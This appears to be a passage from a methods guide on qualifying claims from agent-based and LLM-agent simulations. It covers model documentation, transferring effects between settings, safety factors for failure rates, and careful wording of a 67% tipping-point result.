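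Grimm and colleagues find that many model descriptions are too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the model from them, because modellers describe the model they have in mind. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". For LLM agents, a complete description would also have to include the exact prompts and model versions.

These documents often run to five, ten or more pages and end up in supplements that few people read. Grimm's *Summary ODD* (2020) therefore offers a template for a short version, but advises modellers to write the full one first. A good description lets others rebuild the model, but it isn't evidence that the model is right.

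The patterns in the first part can provide some of that evidence, especially if the modeller didn't use them to build the model. In the experiment that replaced students with LLM agents, for example, the early decline in cooperation was better evidence than the average, because the researchers had used the average to choose the model.

A similar test could apply to the running example. Suppose a researcher adjusts the payoffs until the threshold is 67%, as in real marketplaces. The replicator equation then predicts that the share of keepers grows fastest at about 85% and shrinks fastest at about 26%. If keepers in real marketplaces grow fastest just above 67%, the equation is wrong even though it reproduces the threshold.

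Dave and colleagues place their own simulation below the highest standard of evidence, which is predicting new real-world data.

### Carrying an effect to another setting

A researcher who has measured the effect of a fine on one marketplace may want to know its effect on another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is possible. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result to New York, where people are older. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, the researchers can weight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

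effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

Nobody has to repeat the trial in New York, but somebody has to find out how old New Yorkers are.

Suppose a fine reduces breaches by 20 percentage points in one-off deals between agents and by 4 points in deals between regular partners. On the first marketplace, 80% of deals are one-off, so the fine reduces breaches by about 17 points. On the second, only 30% are one-off, so the expected reduction is about 9 points. The second marketplace's operator can estimate this reduction by measuring only its share of one-off deals, provided that the fine has the same effect within each type of deal on both marketplaces.

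Weighting a result by the wrong groups can introduce an error. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the trial recorded language skills instead of age. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment, and weighting it by language skills would make it wrong. The researcher can't tell from the skills data alone whether this is the case, and so needs to know why the cities differ.

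Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every part that may work differently in the two settings. Leaving a part unmarked assumes it works the same way in both, and others can challenge that assumption. If every part is marked, no result carries over. A diagram comparing the keepers simulation with a real marketplace would need marks on contacts, learning, measurement, payoffs and timing, so the 67% can't carry over until someone measures these parts.

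The formula adds up separate responses, but agents affect one another. A fine that gets some agents to stop breaking deals also makes keeping deals more profitable for everyone else. So researchers would often have to compare many whole marketplaces rather than single deals.

### Safety factors

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns organisations that run several agents that short tests, game-like scenarios, tidy inputs and a limited choice of actions can all hide failures that appear in deployment. A more detailed simulation may look more like real systems in general but be harder to match to any particular one.

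They recommend moving from simulation to an isolated but realistic test, then to a small pilot, and then to full deployment with monitoring. If two stages give different results, the organisation should find out why before going further. They add that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the final system, which can hide problems in how the agents coordinate.

For forecasts, they suggest that the organisation multiply the simulated failure rate p by a safety factor n, which should be larger the less it trusts the simulation. With p = 2% and n = 5, it would plan for a failure rate of 10%.

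This is better than planning for 2%, but Reid and colleagues give no method for choosing n. An organisation could base n on past results. If an earlier simulation gave 2% and the pilot found 6%, n should probably be at least 3 for similar systems.

The rule also fails in some cases. If 100 runs produce no failures, multiplying the observed rate by any factor still gives zero. The organisation should instead multiply the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result, about 3%. The rule assumes that simulations are too optimistic, but simulated customers have sometimes made an agent look worse than it was. It also works only for failure rates, because doubling other figures can give meaningless results, such as 134% for the keepers' threshold.

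The advice is for a single organisation that controls all the agents. It doesn't cover open marketplaces, where agents belong to different people who may want to cheat each other.

### Rewriting the 67% claim

The original sentence was "Agreement-keeping agents take over once they exceed 67%." Even within the model, "take over" is too strong, because 70 keepers among 100 agents lose about a third of the time. Here is an acceptable exploratory version:

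> In a simple model where agents meet once and at random, agents that keep agreements tend to spread once they make up more than 67% of a large population. We invented the payoffs and haven't tested others, so this only suggests that real marketplaces may have a tipping point.

A mechanism claim needs the results of the checks:

If users copy agents that earn more, keeping agreements can have a tipping point, which is the share of agents that must already keep them for the practice to spread. For agents that meet once and at random, the tipping point was 67% with our default payoffs and between 33% and 100% when we varied all four payoffs by up to 0.5. It fell to 50% when a fifth of meetings were with an agent's own kind, and to 10% when partners met for ten rounds. We didn't test agents that learn.

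At the policy level, no version of the 67% is acceptable yet. The researcher could write:

> We don't recommend a target share of keepers, because the model's 67% depends on invented payoffs and nobody has compared it with a real marketplace.

A policy claim would need field data. If a researcher had run a trial of fines, with the following imaginary results, this would be reasonable:

> Across 40 marketplaces, a fine of 0.5 for cheating a keeper lowered the share of keepers needed for keeping to spread. The required share fell from about 75% to about 60% (95% interval 54% to 66%). We expect a similar effect in other marketplaces where partners rarely meet twice, but we haven't tested whether it survives a model update.

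The interval here comes from differences between real marketplaces, so it covers more than the random numbers in a program.

### Wordings from published simulations

Several papers from 2026 qualify their results well. Dave and colleagues write that their finding on private benchmarks "holds where leaderboards drive decisions", which is useful because readers can check whether that describes their own market. They also call their results "candidate dynamics, not claims about real-world markets", which is honest but would fit almost any simulation.

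Ye and colleagues describe one of their null results as "No detected sensitivity in the tested range; not proof of robustness." They had tried only two settings for how often agents were active, so a larger change might still have had an effect.

Itkin calls his equation "a caricature, not a forecast". He gives a more specific caveat for an experiment in which a learning monitor seemed to reduce runaway behaviour, writing that 50 runs are "enough to see a pattern but not enough to bet on it". Readers can then see which result is weak and that more runs would strengthen it.

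But Itkin's conclusion contains a common overstatement: "Institutions should prefer gradual responses over sharp thresholds". His evidence for this policy advice is a simulation of a mechanism, and he observed no institutions. He also says that gradual responses are slow to act, but he doesn't weigh that drawback against the benefit. His results support the narrower claim that, with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, 16% of simulated runs were runaway under the most gradual response and 64% under the sharpest. He does limit his main result to "our model", but he does so in the introduction, not alongside the advice.

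### Are qualifications useful?

A range can change what decision-makers should do, even if they would prefer a single number. Suppose one operator has 90% keepers and another has 70%. Given only a threshold of 67%, both would think they were safe. But if each payoff could be wrong by up to 0.5, with all values equally likely, the threshold is above 90% in only about 3% of payoff combinations and above 70% in 38% of them. As far as payoffs are concerned, the first operator probably doesn't need to act, while the second should measure the payoff from cheating.

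Sometimes the range is too wide to support a decision. Saltelli and colleagues describe a cost-benefit analysis whose estimates range from large losses to large gains. Clients rarely want to hear this, but they need to know that the evidence is too weak to decide on.

A second objection is that authors add the same limitations to every paper and nobody reads them. This is largely true. Pearl and Bareinboim explain that "threats are safer to cite than assumptions", because a warning that results may not generalise makes an author look prudent and commits them to nothing, whereas a precise assumption invites criticism. But the precise assumption is the useful one because anyone can check it, for example by looking at whether agents on a marketplace meet at random.

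Writers can reduce both problems by putting the qualification in the same sentence as the number. People quote individual sentences and rarely include the limitations section. Someone can still cut the qualification, but they would have to do it deliberately.

A sentence has room for only one or two conditions, so the writer should choose those that change the number most and put the rest in the full description of the model. For the keepers, the writer should first state that partners meet only once, because the threshold falls from 67% to 10% when they meet for ten rounds.
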